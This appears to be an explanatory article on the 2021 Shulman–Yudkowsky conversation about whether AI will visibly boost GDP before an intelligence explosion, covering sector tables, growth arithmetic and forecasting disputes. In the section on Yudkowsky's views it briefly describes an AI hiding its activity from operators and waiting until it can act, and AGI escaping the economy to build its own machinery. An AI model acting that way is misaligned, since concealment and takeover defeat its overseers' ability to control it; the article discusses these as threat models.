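# The 2021 Shulman–Yudkowsky exchange on AI, the economy and the speed of takeoff

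## The conversation and the ideas it takes for granted

The Shulman–Yudkowsky exchange is a group-chat conversation from September 2021 about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will visibly transform the economy before it can improve itself without human help. Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought AI would produce a great deal of economic value first. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, expected economic statistics to look ordinary until shortly before the end of the world.

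If economic growth speeds up before humans stop running AI development, governments and firms get some years of clear evidence that something unusual is happening, which gives them time to prepare. Otherwise, they could see no warning in the usual economic figures before that point.

### How it came about

The exchange continued a longer argument in the same chat. On 20 and 21 September, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Yudkowsky debated how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, expected it to come through steady improvement and heavy investment, as most technologies have. Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, mostly pressed the two men to find something they could bet on, but they failed to agree on a bet. Near the end, Christiano suggested that they write down rough predictions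 and have Shulman sanity-check them. The session broke off soon after Yudkowsky wrote that he was running out of energy.

Shulman joined at 20:30 that evening, and he and Yudkowsky wrote back and forth until 22:39. The discussion resumed at 3:05 the next morning and ran until 11:25, with short contributions from Cotra, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI. MIRI (2021) published the log on its blog on 4 December as *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. It is one of a series of chats from that autumn that Bensinger edited and posted chronologically in *2021 MIRI Conversations*.

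MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". People typed their views in a minute or two, often replying to a message that had already scrolled past. The numbers they gave are usually estimates from memory.

### What the log contains

The conversation opens with animal brains, which had already been discussed for much of the afternoon. Yudkowsky had argued that if intelligence came mainly from adding more brain, elephants or dinosaurs should have reached human-level intelligence before humans did, because a large animal can feed a large brain more easily. If he is right, something other than brain size explains human intelligence, and AI may also need a new idea rather than larger networks.

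Shulman replied that intelligence may benefit an elephant less than a human. The claimed correlation between IQ and job success is 0.6 or more for a scientist but nearer 0.2 for simple manual work, and he guessed 0.1 or 0.05 for an animal without hands or complex food. He conceded that this does not fully explain the gap, since elephants weigh about 40 times as much as humans, although the difference in energy budget is smaller. He also pointed to differences in brain structure. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has more than three times as many cortical neurons as the 76-gram brain of a capybara, a large rodent. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, where they seem to control the trunk. He leaned towards the view that size, experience and what a brain gets rewarded for explain most of the difference, but added that nobody had shown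 this conclusively.

Shulman then turned to the US economy. He rejected what he called the "regulation strangles all big GDP boosts" story and went through an official breakdown of national output by industry, picking out sectors where he thought the law left room for automation. He claimed that sufficiently capable chatbots could more than double output, even allowing for the Baumol effect, the drag on growth from sectors whose productivity lags behind. He sided with Christiano on trend breaks, which are sudden departures from the earlier path of a measured quantity. He cited the research group AI Impacts, which had searched the history of technology for such jumps and found nuclear weapons to be an extreme case.

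Yudkowsky asked how far Shulman had reached these opinions independently of Christiano and Open Philanthropy. Cotra joked that the dependence ran the other way, and called Shulman "the source of all opinions". Shulman replied that he had worked on brain evolution independently and long before, that his views on the shares of the economy were his own, and that the AI Impacts data had narrowed an impression he already held about jumps. So Shulman's agreement with Christiano is not independent confirmation on every point, though his judgement about the economic sectors is his own.

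The conversation then became less orderly. Yudkowsky applied Shulman's style of reasoning to the Covid-19 pandemic and thought it would have predicted a far better response than the world managed. He asked what events would show that "we're in the Eliezerverse", the chat's name for a world that behaves as Yudkowsky expects (the "Paulverse" is Christiano's). Shulman first warned him, "You may be confusing my views and Paul's". He later said one sign would be huge kinks in graphs of AI performance on programming or Putnam mathematics competition problems, caused by a single discovery rather than more spending. He also predicted that use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that the buyers would profit. Yudkowsky found that plausible too, so it is a poor test of whose view is right. They were arguing about machine translation and Amazon's warehouses when Shulman went to bed.

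Shah opened the next morning by trying to sort the agreements from the disagreements. He thought everyone accepted extending past trends as a first guess and agreed that choosing which trend to extend takes judgement. The deeper disagreement, in his account, was about whether there is one underlying capacity, roughly general cognition, that humans have and animals such as chimps lack. Yudkowsky's side believes there is, and expects AI to go from having none of it to having it at human level or above with nothing in between. Christiano's side believes there are only more and more general methods, with correspondingly greater effects. Shah inferred that no bet could pay out before the final stage, because both sides predict the same things until then. This inference is slightly too strong, because Yudkowsky had agreed the evening before that large kinks in performance graphs were much more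 likely on his view than on Christiano's, though he declined to predict them for the next three years in particular. Shah also drew up his list with Christiano in mind, so it cannot be taken as a summary of Shulman's views.

Bensinger's part is to correct Cotra, who had cited a bet between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan on whether the world would end by 2030 as proof that Yudkowsky held firm views on timing. Bensinger points out that Yudkowsky had called the bet "kind of a joke". The rest of the morning's discussion is about scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's error and its size, data and training computation, and how far to trust them to continue.

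Robots and states, which later became central to Shulman's thinking, barely appear in the conversation. Robots get a few lines as a way to automate factories, warehouses and restaurants, and only Shah mentions factories that build more factories, in a parenthesis. States come up as regulating, mishandling a pandemic and building the atomic bomb, but nobody works out how rival governments would behave once AI became profitable. Other conversations cover some of this. Christiano and colleagues discuss self-building factories on the afternoon of 21 September. In a chat of 14 September, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, Yudkowsky predicts that governments will not prepare or coordinate competently. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, from 25 September, he, Shulman and the researcher Richard Ngo discuss possible coordination between the United States and China. Shulman set out his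 fuller account of robots and states only later, in long interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 and the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in 2024.

### The vocabulary

The participants knew one another's terms and rarely stopped to define them.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is not AGI because it could only play Go. A single system that could keep a company's accounts and run its research laboratory would come much closer.

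Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A gradual takeoff is called soft or slow, and an abrupt one hard or fast. Cotra recalled Yudkowsky allowing that takeoff might take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years. Christiano replied that an AI able to do it in two hours must come after one able to do it in two years, and Yudkowsky agreed. They disagreed about how much time would separate those two systems. Christiano expected it to be years, while Yudkowsky doubted that it had to be more than two years.

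An intelligence explosion, also called "foom" in the chat, is rapid, accelerating AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. Christiano illustrated it with a simplified model in which human researchers and AI researchers work separately and neither group needs the other. AI output doubles once a year while humans do the work. When AI takes over, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. If each later doubling also took half as long as the one before, the first eight after AI took over would take just under twelve months in total and multiply output 256 times. Real limits would interrupt the series at some point, but we can't work out where from the arithmetic. The model does show why people who take the idea seriously care so much about when AI takes over the research.

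Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. A loaf of bread that sells for $4 adds $4 to GDP, and the flour the baker bought isn't counted again because the price of the loaf already includes it. World GDP is the sum of every country's GDP.

Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. For an economy that grows at a yearly rate *g*, it equals ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*). At 3% a year, the rate Shah used as his example of ordinary growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano used doubling times in his forecast that world output would double within four years before it ever doubled within one.

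### Why a large change can leave GDP almost still

Much of the argument depends on GDP, which responds weakly to a revolution in any single industry. Suppose an industry makes up 1% of output and grows tenfold while everything else stays the same. Its contribution goes from 1 out of 100 to 10 out of 109, so the whole economy grows by 9%. In general, an industry with share *s* that grows by a factor *k* raises GDP by a fraction *s* × (*k* − 1). Spread over ten years, the 9% comes to less than one percentage point of extra growth a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary booms and recessions, even though the change would be obvious to anyone who worked in the industry.

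The calculation also assumes that prices stay the same, but a technology that makes something ten times more plentiful usually makes it cheaper. If the price falls as fast as the quantity rises, people still spend 1% of their money on it. Statisticians who measure real growth with continually updated weights would then record a gain of only about 2.3%. A free service may add almost nothing to measured growth, however much people use it.

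By the same formula, an industry with 1% of output would have to grow 101-fold to double GDP on its own, and one with 10% would have to grow elevenfold. If every industry grew together, each would only need to double. This is why Shulman went through the economy sector by sector instead of relying on one spectacular use of AI, and why the size of the sectors AI cannot enter matters so much.

In the earlier chat, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that a large advance in one part of the economy can have little effect on GDP. Christiano expected robots to halve the human work in manufacturing "with very modest increases in GDP" from that change in particular. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised to see Tesla fully automate a car factory, and he too expected almost no effect on GDP. He described world GDP as the sum of more little things than almost anything else, with so many bottlenecks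 between them that a large increase in one barely raises the total.

Conversely, a modest rise in GDP can conceal a momentous change, as in an example Yudkowsky gave. Suppose that producing computing capacity accounts for 2.5% of world output and then quadruples. World GDP rises by 7.5% (he rounded it to 10%), about as much as in two or three ordinary years. But AI research now has four times the flow of new hardware, and Yudkowsky said that this kind of rise, unlike GDP growth as such, began to look to him like part of an intelligence explosion.

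## Shulman's position: large economic gains before human-level AI

Shulman never set out his view as a single argument. In the Shulman and Yudkowsky log it comes in pieces, some in his long opening message and some in short replies later that evening. Arranged in order, he claims that:

1. Existing law leaves much of the economy open to automation.
2. AI that reasons less well than people in general still has advantages over them, such as far more experience.
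3. AI will therefore produce a lot of economic value before it reaches broadly human level.
4. Once it does reach that level, an intelligence explosion follows in less than a year.
5. Economic impact grows faster than linearly as AI improves, partly because later AI can manage its own introduction.

### Where the law leaves room

Shulman surveyed the economy sector by sector using the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised Estimate)* (2021), an estimate of national output for the first quarter of that year.

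The table compares the industry sizes he gave with the Bureau's. Unless otherwise noted, the Bureau's figure is the industry's value added, which is the value of its output minus what it buys from other firms. The figures are annual rates, meaning the total for a full year at that quarter's pace.

| Sector | Size Shulman gave | Bureau of Economic Analysis | What AI would do | What he thought held it back |
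|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | "trillions" | $2,444bn | Run robotic factories | Robots could do too few tasks cheaply enough |
| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | $620bn, including all transport | Control warehouse robots | Robotics software |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | No separate line | Drive vehicles | Accident rates still above human level, and cost |
| Restaurants, grocery stores, hotels | About $1 trillion | $574bn for restaurants and hotels; groceries fall under retail ($1,315bn) | Take orders, track stock, later do manual work | Robots too expensive to replace low-wage staff |
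| Software | Nearly $500bn | $458bn of business investment in software | Help develop software | Almost no regulation; he named no obstacle |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | $1,805bn, including insurance | Sales and management | He named none |
| Sales and marketing | "big" | No separate line | Sell through persuasive chatbots | Little regulation; he named no other obstacle |
| Licensed professions | No figure | $1,640bn for health care and social assistance; no line for law | Advise a licence holder, who carries out the advice | Licensing, which this arrangement would satisfy |
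| Housing and construction | Hundreds of billions | $940bn for construction | Make permitted building more efficient | Limits on what people may build |

Shulman's industry sizes are mostly right, though they are rough enough that they would be hard to get wrong. The page he cited lists spending by type, and the breakdown by industry comes twelve pages later. His software figure matches a line on the cited page. His figures for restaurants and finance may also come from there, since consumers spent $867 billion on restaurants and hotels and $1,261 billion on financial services and insurance. But spending overstates the size of the restaurant industry, because a diner's bill also pays for the work of farmers and food manufacturers. Restaurants and hotels added only $574 billion in value, so he would have to include a good part of grocery retailing to reach a trillion. His finance figure is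 too low, since that industry added $1.8 trillion.

Shulman's estimates for warehouses and driving are harder to check. He put each at hundreds of billions of dollars, while the Bureau puts all transport and warehousing, including airlines and railways, at $620 billion. Some driving is counted in other industries (a plumber's driving counts towards construction), so neither figure is necessarily wrong. But logistics includes a lot of driving, so adding his two estimates would count some of the work twice.

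Manufacturing, transport and warehousing, retail, restaurants and hotels, and finance together made up about 31% of GDP, or 42% with health care and construction. But the gain from automating an industry differs from the industry's size. In that quarter, pay and benefits came to 61% of the value added by non-financial corporations. If manufacturing is typical, its wage bill was about $1.5 trillion a year, which is the most that automation could save in labour costs if factories' output stayed the same. Any larger gain would have to come from making more goods or better ones.

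Shulman's argument depends more on the obstacles to AI in each sector than on the sector's size. In manufacturing, warehouses, driving and restaurants, he said the obstacle was the state of the technology or its cost. He pointed out that robotic factories were already legal and that a manufacturer can build its next factory in a friendlier jurisdiction. Farmers and food processors could already use software to control their machinery. Even in pharmaceuticals, which he placed in the most regulated tenth of sectors, start-ups were using AI for drug design and had met no regulatory barriers.

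This is a good answer to someone who thinks the law is the main obstacle in 2021, but it can't show that the law would stay permissive once AI threatened whole occupations. It also makes the argument depend more on engineering. If warehouse robots need software close to human intelligence before they can handle most goods, the gains there will come late, perhaps no earlier than AGI. Software, sales and much of finance are safer examples for Shulman because they don't need robots. He also thought automating restaurants would be a lower priority than automating high-wage work if both cost about the same to develop and run.

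### Why weaker AI could still be valuable

Shulman wrote that "tons of economic value is likely to leak out" before broadly human-level AGI. He expected that value to come from AI that combined "worse general intelligence" with advantages "like huge experience".

He didn't explain the combination in the chat, but insurance enquiries can illustrate it. Someone who answers them learns from the few thousand cases she handles herself, while an AI system can learn from the records of millions of cases, and every copy starts with what the system has learned. The system might answer most enquiries better than she does even if it would be very bad at running the insurance company.

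Computers had already done something similar with arithmetic, an example Shulman used in 2024 in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Early machines were not generally intelligent and used a tiny fraction of the computation in a human brain, but they beat people at doing long calculations reliably and eliminated the job of "human computer".

In the same interview he pointed out that an AI model can work all 8,760 hours of the year. At $100 an hour, that comes to $876,000 worth of labour. He was describing mature AI that could match highly paid professionals, so that figure doesn't apply to the weaker systems he had in mind in 2021. Those systems would still have the advantage in hours, since even a mediocre customer-service system can work through the night.

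Shulman also argued from how companies were using AI at the time. Yudkowsky had suggested that AI chips might sell in enormous numbers for uses on the economic fringes, such as virtual girlfriends. Shulman thought this "randomly off from existing reality". He said the big technology companies were quickly building AI into their web services and internal processes, where they had the expertise and regulation didn't stop them. He thought ten times the FAANGs (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google) was a fairer picture of the potential market.

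He never said how much he meant by "tons". Several of the opportunities he listed were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A business producing $300 billion a year would be huge, but that is only about 1.4% of US GDP, less than the economy's real growth in 2019 (2.2%). AI could therefore produce value on that scale while growth stayed much as Yudkowsky expected. Growth would clearly accelerate only if several gains of this size arrived close together, year after year.

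Shulman allowed for people using AI badly. He said that past growth already contains "a normal rate of insanity and screwups", and his examples included the failure to scale up neural networks sooner and anti-AI regulation driven by anger at social media. He thought AI would be so powerful that the gains would still be very large after "a historically typical haircut". One difficulty with this reply is that such mistakes delay gains as well as reduce them. Many past technologies took decades to spread, and society could wait for them. If AGI arrives a few years after the first really useful systems, an ordinary delay might use up most of the period in which Shulman expects the gains.

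### Could chatbots double GDP?

Shulman's boldest economic claim is that "legions of super charismatic AI chatbots" could more than double GDP by selling things, doing the other work on his list and coaching manual workers to perform like more skilled workers.

Coaching matters because it would let AI contribute to physical work before robots can do it. A novice with a phone and an earpiece could repair a boiler while an expert AI system watched and told him what to do next. Without something like this, the claim that GDP could double would be much harder to defend. If only the industries that make up 31% of GDP grew, they would have to expand more than fourfold at constant prices to double the total, and customers would have to want all that extra output. Whether bottlenecks elsewhere would prevent a doubling has to be tested separately.

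Shulman's claim is about what such chatbots could do if they existed. He didn't predict that GDP would double before AGI, and he immediately gave two reasons why it might not.

One is competition for talent. If AI can do this much, work on AI and computer hardware becomes extraordinarily valuable, and researchers' wages in those fields rise very high. Much of the available talent then goes into the intelligence explosion instead of selling insurance or coaching plumbers. The economy would have the resources to grow quickly but would use many of them to improve AI.

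The other reason applies earlier, while AI still can't fully automate AI research. The weaknesses that prevent this would also "mess up activity in these other sectors to varying degrees". For instance, a system that loses track of long projects would be a poor researcher and a poor construction manager.

These two qualifications make the period for Shulman's boom shorter than the list of sectors suggests. AI has to be good enough to transform ordinary work but not yet good enough to take over its own development. His case depends on the words "to varying degrees", because AI's remaining weaknesses have to matter much less in some jobs than in research. This is plausible for taking restaurant orders, where a mistake does little harm and each task lasts two minutes, but less obvious for management, where one bad decision can undo months of work.

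### What happens once AI reaches human level

Yudkowsky at first thought that Shulman's optimism about the economy came from "longer timelines", a belief that AGI was still far off. When Yudkowsky said that "incredibly powerful tech" sounded like long timelines to him, Shulman answered "No." Yudkowsky said he meant technology that stays incredibly powerful for more than six months and so has time to enter the economy. Shulman then said that broadly human-level AGI would mean an intelligence explosion or the end of the world in less than a year.

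Shulman and Yudkowsky were talking about two different lengths of time. A timeline runs from the present to AGI, while Shulman's argument depends on the gap between AI that is useful across much of the economy and AGI. If useful systems arrive in 2025 and AGI in 2030, the timeline from 2021 is short, but companies still have five years to put the systems to work. If AGI arrives in 2060 and useful systems only six months earlier, the timeline is long, but there is almost no time for a boom. Shulman could therefore expect both AGI soon and large gains first. His argument requires a gap long enough for firms to adopt the technology, and in 2021 he didn't say how long he thought it would be.

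Shulman gave little direct argument for "less than a year" in the chat. His remark about researchers' wages suggests the mechanism, which is that AI able to do research would be worth more in AI laboratories than almost anywhere else. In 2023 he discussed his model of an intelligence explosion at length in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. The following year, 80,000 Hours summarised part of his picture as a jump in the supply of outstanding AI researchers from 10,000 to 10 million or more. In that interview Shulman said governments might struggle to respond if automated research had cut the doubling time of AI software capabilities from about a year to six months, three months or one month by the time systems were roughly human-like. This conditional example makes a very short final stage easier to picture but doesn't establish the one-year limit.

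On this point Shulman is close to Yudkowsky. Both expect the last stage to be very fast.

### Why the gains would speed up

Finally, Shulman claims that economic impact increases "superlinearly", so each further improvement in AI adds more than the one before. He reasons that later AI can better manage its own introduction, and that "human complementarities", the parts of the work that still need people, no longer limit it.

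Suppose AI does a fraction *a* of the tasks in a job at negligible cost and in no time, and a person does the rest. If every unit of output needs all the tasks, the person can now produce 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times as much as before. Automating half of the tasks doubles output per worker, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises output far more than automating the first half. This model is simplified, since real AI takes time and money to run, but it illustrates how steady progress in ability can produce accelerating economic effects.

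Introducing AI also takes human work, such as connecting the new system to old software, rewriting procedures, training staff and dealing with regulators. As long as only people can do this work, a shortage of workers slows adoption, however good the AI is. More capable systems could do more of it. In 2024 Shulman gave the example of unlimited cheap AI lawyers, who would make it easier to get through bad paperwork.

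He also roughly quantified the claim in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that each doubling of computation had historically brought perhaps one-fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. At that rate, doubling revenue takes 32 times the computation. He expected the fraction to rise to one or more as AI became able to replace people across most tasks. Ten doublings of computation, about a thousandfold increase, would multiply revenue by 4 at the old rate and by about 1,000 at a rate of one.

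Shulman's explanation was that computers had so far supplied only one kind of input. The world does billions of times more arithmetic than it did when human computers did it, but nobody earns billions of times what those people were paid, because the other inputs needed to make arithmetic useful did not grow with it. When a country's population doubles, it gets more of every kind of worker, and once investment catches up, output can double or more. AI that could do any job would raise output in the same way, by adding every kind of labor.

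Shulman used the same reasoning to explain why growth had not already accelerated. He estimated that an H100, an Nvidia chip, might perform about as much computation as a human brain. Adding 10 million of them in a year to a world of 8 billion people would increase the total computation done by brains and chips by about 0.1%. On this account, flat growth in the first decades of computing is weak evidence of what will happen once machines do a large share of the world's thinking. His one-fifth figure covers the revenue of only one industry, though, and a rise in it would not by itself show that GDP was about to accelerate.

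If the effect does grow this way, it also weakens the early warning. Most of the gains come when AI can do nearly all of the work, and Shulman himself thinks AGI would then bring an intelligence explosion in less than a year. People would see a boom well in advance only if AI spent several years able to do most of the work in many jobs while still needing human researchers.

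## Yudkowsky's position: ordinary growth until AI no longer needs the economy

Yudkowsky agreed with Shulman that the last stage would be very fast, but he expected almost no sign of it in economic statistics beforehand. On 14 September 2021, a week before the exchange, he typed a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* and then argued with Christiano, who pictured the end very differently. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at 5% a year until everybody fell over dead in three seconds. (Christiano later put the current rate at 3–4%.) The three seconds may be an exaggeration, but he meant that no period of explosive growth would come in between.

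### A ladder of minds

Yudkowsky described the steps a week later, in his chat with Christiano and Cotra. He expected the economy to accept little input from chimps, then from "village idiots", and then from "weird immigrants". After that there might be a strange period, of perhaps three months or two years, when half-genius systems existed but nobody would let them build houses. Finally, the AGI would start its own economy.

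These minds stay out of the economy for different reasons. Yudkowsky called chimps nearly useless because their intelligence isn't general, while building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy at once. A village idiot can follow simple instructions, but someone has to check the work, which uses up much of the gain. An immigrant may be as capable as anyone and still have no right to work, and Yudkowsky often pointed out that the whole developed world rejects open borders. AI could therefore improve enormously while the economy hardly changed, because AI would be too limited at first and shut out later.

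AGI gets around both problems because it doesn't need anyone to hire it, license it or buy from it. Yudkowsky imagined it building its own molecular machinery outside the economy, where the bottlenecks that normally keep GDP on its trend wouldn't hold it back. He compared this with early humans, whose rise became unstoppable once they began to increase their own food supply instead of living on what the savanna offered.

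A weakness of the ladder is that it ranks whole minds. It has no place for Shulman's weak reasoner with huge experience, which might reason like a village idiot but has studied the records of millions of insurance cases. Yudkowsky knew that AI was uneven in this way, and wrote that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was less deeply general than a chimp but beat chimps at a wide range of problems. To show that an uneven system would add little to the economy, he also has to argue that incomplete abilities are worth very little.

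### Why 95% of the technology can have almost no effect

Yudkowsky's example is a self-replicating organism, such as an artificial bacterium. He said that having 95% of the technology to invent one doesn't get you even 10% of the impact. If a laboratory made a cell that could feed, repair itself and build all its proteins but couldn't copy its DNA, the laboratory would only ever have that one cell. If the scientists added the missing step and the cell divided every half-hour, they would have about 280 trillion cells after a day, as long as the food lasted.

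He thought Christiano's essay kept appealing to the opposite intuition, that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. In his commentary he gave three reasons to doubt it:

- **Ability doesn't rise in step with technology.** A system can contain 19 of the 20 critical insights and still lack most of the ability.
- **The outside world has thresholds too.** An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait, while one that can hide everything can act.
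- **Self-improvement compounds.** A small difference in how well AI improves itself can produce an enormous difference in the result.

He illustrated the last point with a nuclear reactor. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous generation. Suppose two reactors each start with a million neutrons, one with a factor of 0.999 and the other with a factor of 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first has about 45 neutrons and the second has about 22 billion, although their factors differ by only 0.2%.

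Yudkowsky also cited historical cases in which impact did not build up gradually. He knew of no cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He estimated that chimps have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but not 10% of humanity's effect on the environment. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

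Cotra had a good answer to the last case in a follow-up to the Shulman and Yudkowsky chat. The first flight didn't transform travel, she said. Aircraft did that decades later, after a lot of investment. On Christiano's view, she said, AI had already had its equivalent of the first flight and was now in the long period of improvement. The Flyer shows that a machine can suddenly gain a new ability, but its effect on the economy was gradual.

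Yudkowsky's cases show that similar technology needn't have a similar impact, but not how fast AI would move once it crossed the threshold. A quantity that grows by a factor of 1.001 each generation takes 693 generations to double. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, but if each round of AI improvement took a month, doubling would take 58 years. A sudden takeoff requires either a factor well above one or very short rounds. Yudkowsky had reasons to expect a fast process, since an AI could read its own code, copy itself and experiment on the copies, none of which a human can do. But these are additional claims about AI that don't follow from the existence of a threshold.

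The organism is also a poor guide to the value of AI below the threshold. An AI that can't improve itself can still do useful work, such as answering insurance enquiries, whereas a cell that almost replicates lacks the one ability that would have made it important. The example is therefore much better evidence for a sudden intelligence explosion, which Shulman also expected, than for the absence of large gains beforehand.

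Yudkowsky argued that GPT-3 had few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", like a car that could drive itself in 99% of situations. Christiano replied that GPT-3's stupidity mattered much more than its failure to cover every case. If Christiano is right, each smarter model will be useful for more work and the gains will build up over the years, whereas on Yudkowsky's view most of the value comes when the last missing piece is in place, and by then AGI may be only months away.

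Yudkowsky thought the economy had a threshold of its own, because cleverness brought no reward until there was enough of it to get past the bureaucracy. Making e-gold, an early digital currency, 10% better was no use because e-gold was already illegal. Someone had to invent Bitcoin, which held off regulators long enough to grow to a trillion dollars. This is a good example of an all-or-nothing market, but Shulman had deliberately listed sectors where AI wouldn't have to get past a regulator.

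### What his view permits

Yudkowsky told Shulman that his worldview "permits but does not mandate" a couple of years of strangely powerful AI before the end. He thought such a period would fit well with how messy history is, especially if it helped nobody. His view equally allowed AI to reach the level of a chimp, be worth very little, and then improve rapidly once it could think in a fully general way.

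The table collects his judgements on what might happen before AGI takes over. Most come from the two earlier chats.

| Possible event | How it fits Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|
| World output doubles within four years | He was very confident that it wouldn't |
| Half-genius systems appear for a few months or years | Possible but not necessary |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming model, stagnates for five years | He would have no right to be very surprised |
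| Codex leaps ahead within two years and programmers adopt it everywhere | He would have no right to be very surprised |
| Widespread but limited AI produces 10% growth | Possible, though it would sound much more like Christiano's forecast |
| Spending on AGI projects reaches $10 trillion | Possible, but Christiano's view predicts it perhaps 20 times more strongly |
| Tesla gears up to build a factory that can fully duplicate itself | Clear evidence for Christiano's view |

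So an event that Yudkowsky's view allows can still be strong evidence against it. Someone who initially thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to be right should give Christiano's view a probability of about 95% if spending reached $10 trillion and Yudkowsky's factor of 20 were correct.

It is much harder for events to support Yudkowsky's position. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted crazy things at the end and nothing unusual before it, so he couldn't tell what it ruled out. He also objected when Yudkowsky said history had caught people like Christiano off guard, because Yudkowsky hadn't made the predictions that would earn him credit. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't think he knew much about the period before the end.

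Christiano suggested that early signs favouring Yudkowsky would include AI that looked very smart but added little value, and slow growth of the AI industry as a whole, since Christiano expected the industry to reach absurd levels quite fast. But Yudkowsky hadn't predicted a small AI industry. When Shulman forecast huge growth in the use of AI chips, Yudkowsky said that this could happen in a world that "stays economically sad", if the chips went into entertainment and not into core production loops, where the output, such as chips, machines and factories, is used to produce more. A large AI industry is therefore weak evidence against him, unless it also speeds up growth elsewhere.

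### Whose prediction is narrower?

Yudkowsky thought Christiano and Shulman were making the riskier forecast, because each needed a specific story about an economic boom. In his commentary on Christiano's essay, he spelled out what that story required:

1. AI becomes general enough to double the world economy in four years, but not general enough to build much better AI.
2. This happens about five years before anyone builds AI that can.
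3. Firms adopt it on a massive scale within about a year, despite regulations on how they must do things.
4. No rival finds the more general kind of AI while the boom is under way.

He called this "asking for a specific miracle". If each condition had an 80% chance and they were independent, all four would hold only 41% of the time. But they aren't independent, because the first, second and fourth are all more likely if general AI is hard to find. The list is also aimed at Christiano's four-year doubling, whereas Shulman had claimed only that a lot of economic value would appear before AGI, which could be true without a doubling or a five-year gap.

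In the follow-up chat, Shulman argued that Yudkowsky's forecast also required a miracle. He thought feedback from AI into better chips and software was already enough to produce wildly accelerating progress. If AGI also arrived through a huge leap in algorithms at exactly that moment, this would be a "separate, additional miracle", so the forecast should take a big probability penalty. Yudkowsky replied to Cotra in the same chat that the Wright Flyer didn't have to contain a new kind of steel to be the first machine to fly. This is a fair answer if a small technical step can take AI over the threshold, but Yudkowsky still has to explain why such a step would have an effect that Shulman considers very rare.

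Cotra objected more generally that Yudkowsky was presenting his view as more uncertain and open to anything than Christiano's, when he actually had "a narrower distribution" because he was more confident that powerful AGI would arrive soon. A distribution is how someone spreads probability over possible outcomes. Someone who gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within ten years has a narrower distribution than someone who spreads the same 70% over forty years.

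Part of her evidence was wrong. She had just attributed to Yudkowsky a probability of more than two-thirds that the world would be doomed by 2030, but Bensinger added a note to the transcript in November saying this was a misunderstanding. Her objection doesn't depend on that number. Yudkowsky was vague about what weaker AI would do, but very confident that output wouldn't double in four years before the end.

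Christiano also asked why a messy, unpredictable future should favour Yudkowsky's view. Both agreed that AGI would arrive eventually, and Christiano was only adding that something else would come first. Yudkowsky answered that people look back on past surprises, see how neatly everything fits together, and expect the future to be just as neat. This is a reason for less confidence in any detailed forecast, including the forecast that growth will stay near its usual rate until the very end. While AI is weak, Yudkowsky's growth forecast looks safe because almost everyone else would make the same one. It becomes a bold prediction only if AI gets very powerful and growth still doesn't change.

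### How much disaster to add

In the Shulman and Yudkowsky log, most of this disagreement appears as a dispute about method. Yudkowsky complained that Shulman's survey of the economy read like an endless list of "cheerfully optimistic ingredients" that didn't say how many teaspoons of disaster to add. He cited the pandemic as an example of what this approach gets wrong. He asked for an average, concrete scenario as full of disasters as a history book, but Shulman never wrote one.

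The disasters Yudkowsky had in mind were often mundane. Companies might take customer service, which they already hated and had outsourced, and make it even worse by replacing it with chatbots. AI translation might become good and spread widely, but he would have been much more impressed if it also helped people find work across borders and contributed to world GDP. Shulman thought good translation would create hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year, such as by making outsourcing easier. Yudkowsky thought this was possible but gave it no more than a 50% chance.

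Shulman answered with the "historically typical haircut", a discount for the usual rate of blunders. The next morning, Cotra asked Yudkowsky about a version of the same point, that past trends result from everything that happened in the world, including the stupidity. Anyone who extends such a trend has therefore already allowed for stupidity.

This argument holds for forecasts that extend a trend. If 5% of firms adopt a technology each year despite bad managers and botched installations, a forecaster who extends the 5% shouldn't lower it to account for those problems, because it already reflects them. But Shulman predicted gains well above the GDP trend by estimating the potential gain from the size of each sector and what AI could do there. To turn that estimate into a forecast, he needed to know what share of the potential gain people usually achieve, and he didn't give a figure.

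The effect on growth depends heavily on how much of AI's potential people waste. Suppose AI could double output over five years if people used it perfectly. If they waste 80% of that potential, output ends up 20% higher than it would have been, which adds about 3.7 percentage points to growth each year and would be hard to miss. If they waste 95%, output ends up only 5% higher, which adds about one point a year and could easily be mistaken for an ordinary boom. AI would be a huge industry in both cases, so Shulman could be right that it is "still a lot bigger" while Yudkowsky was right about GDP.

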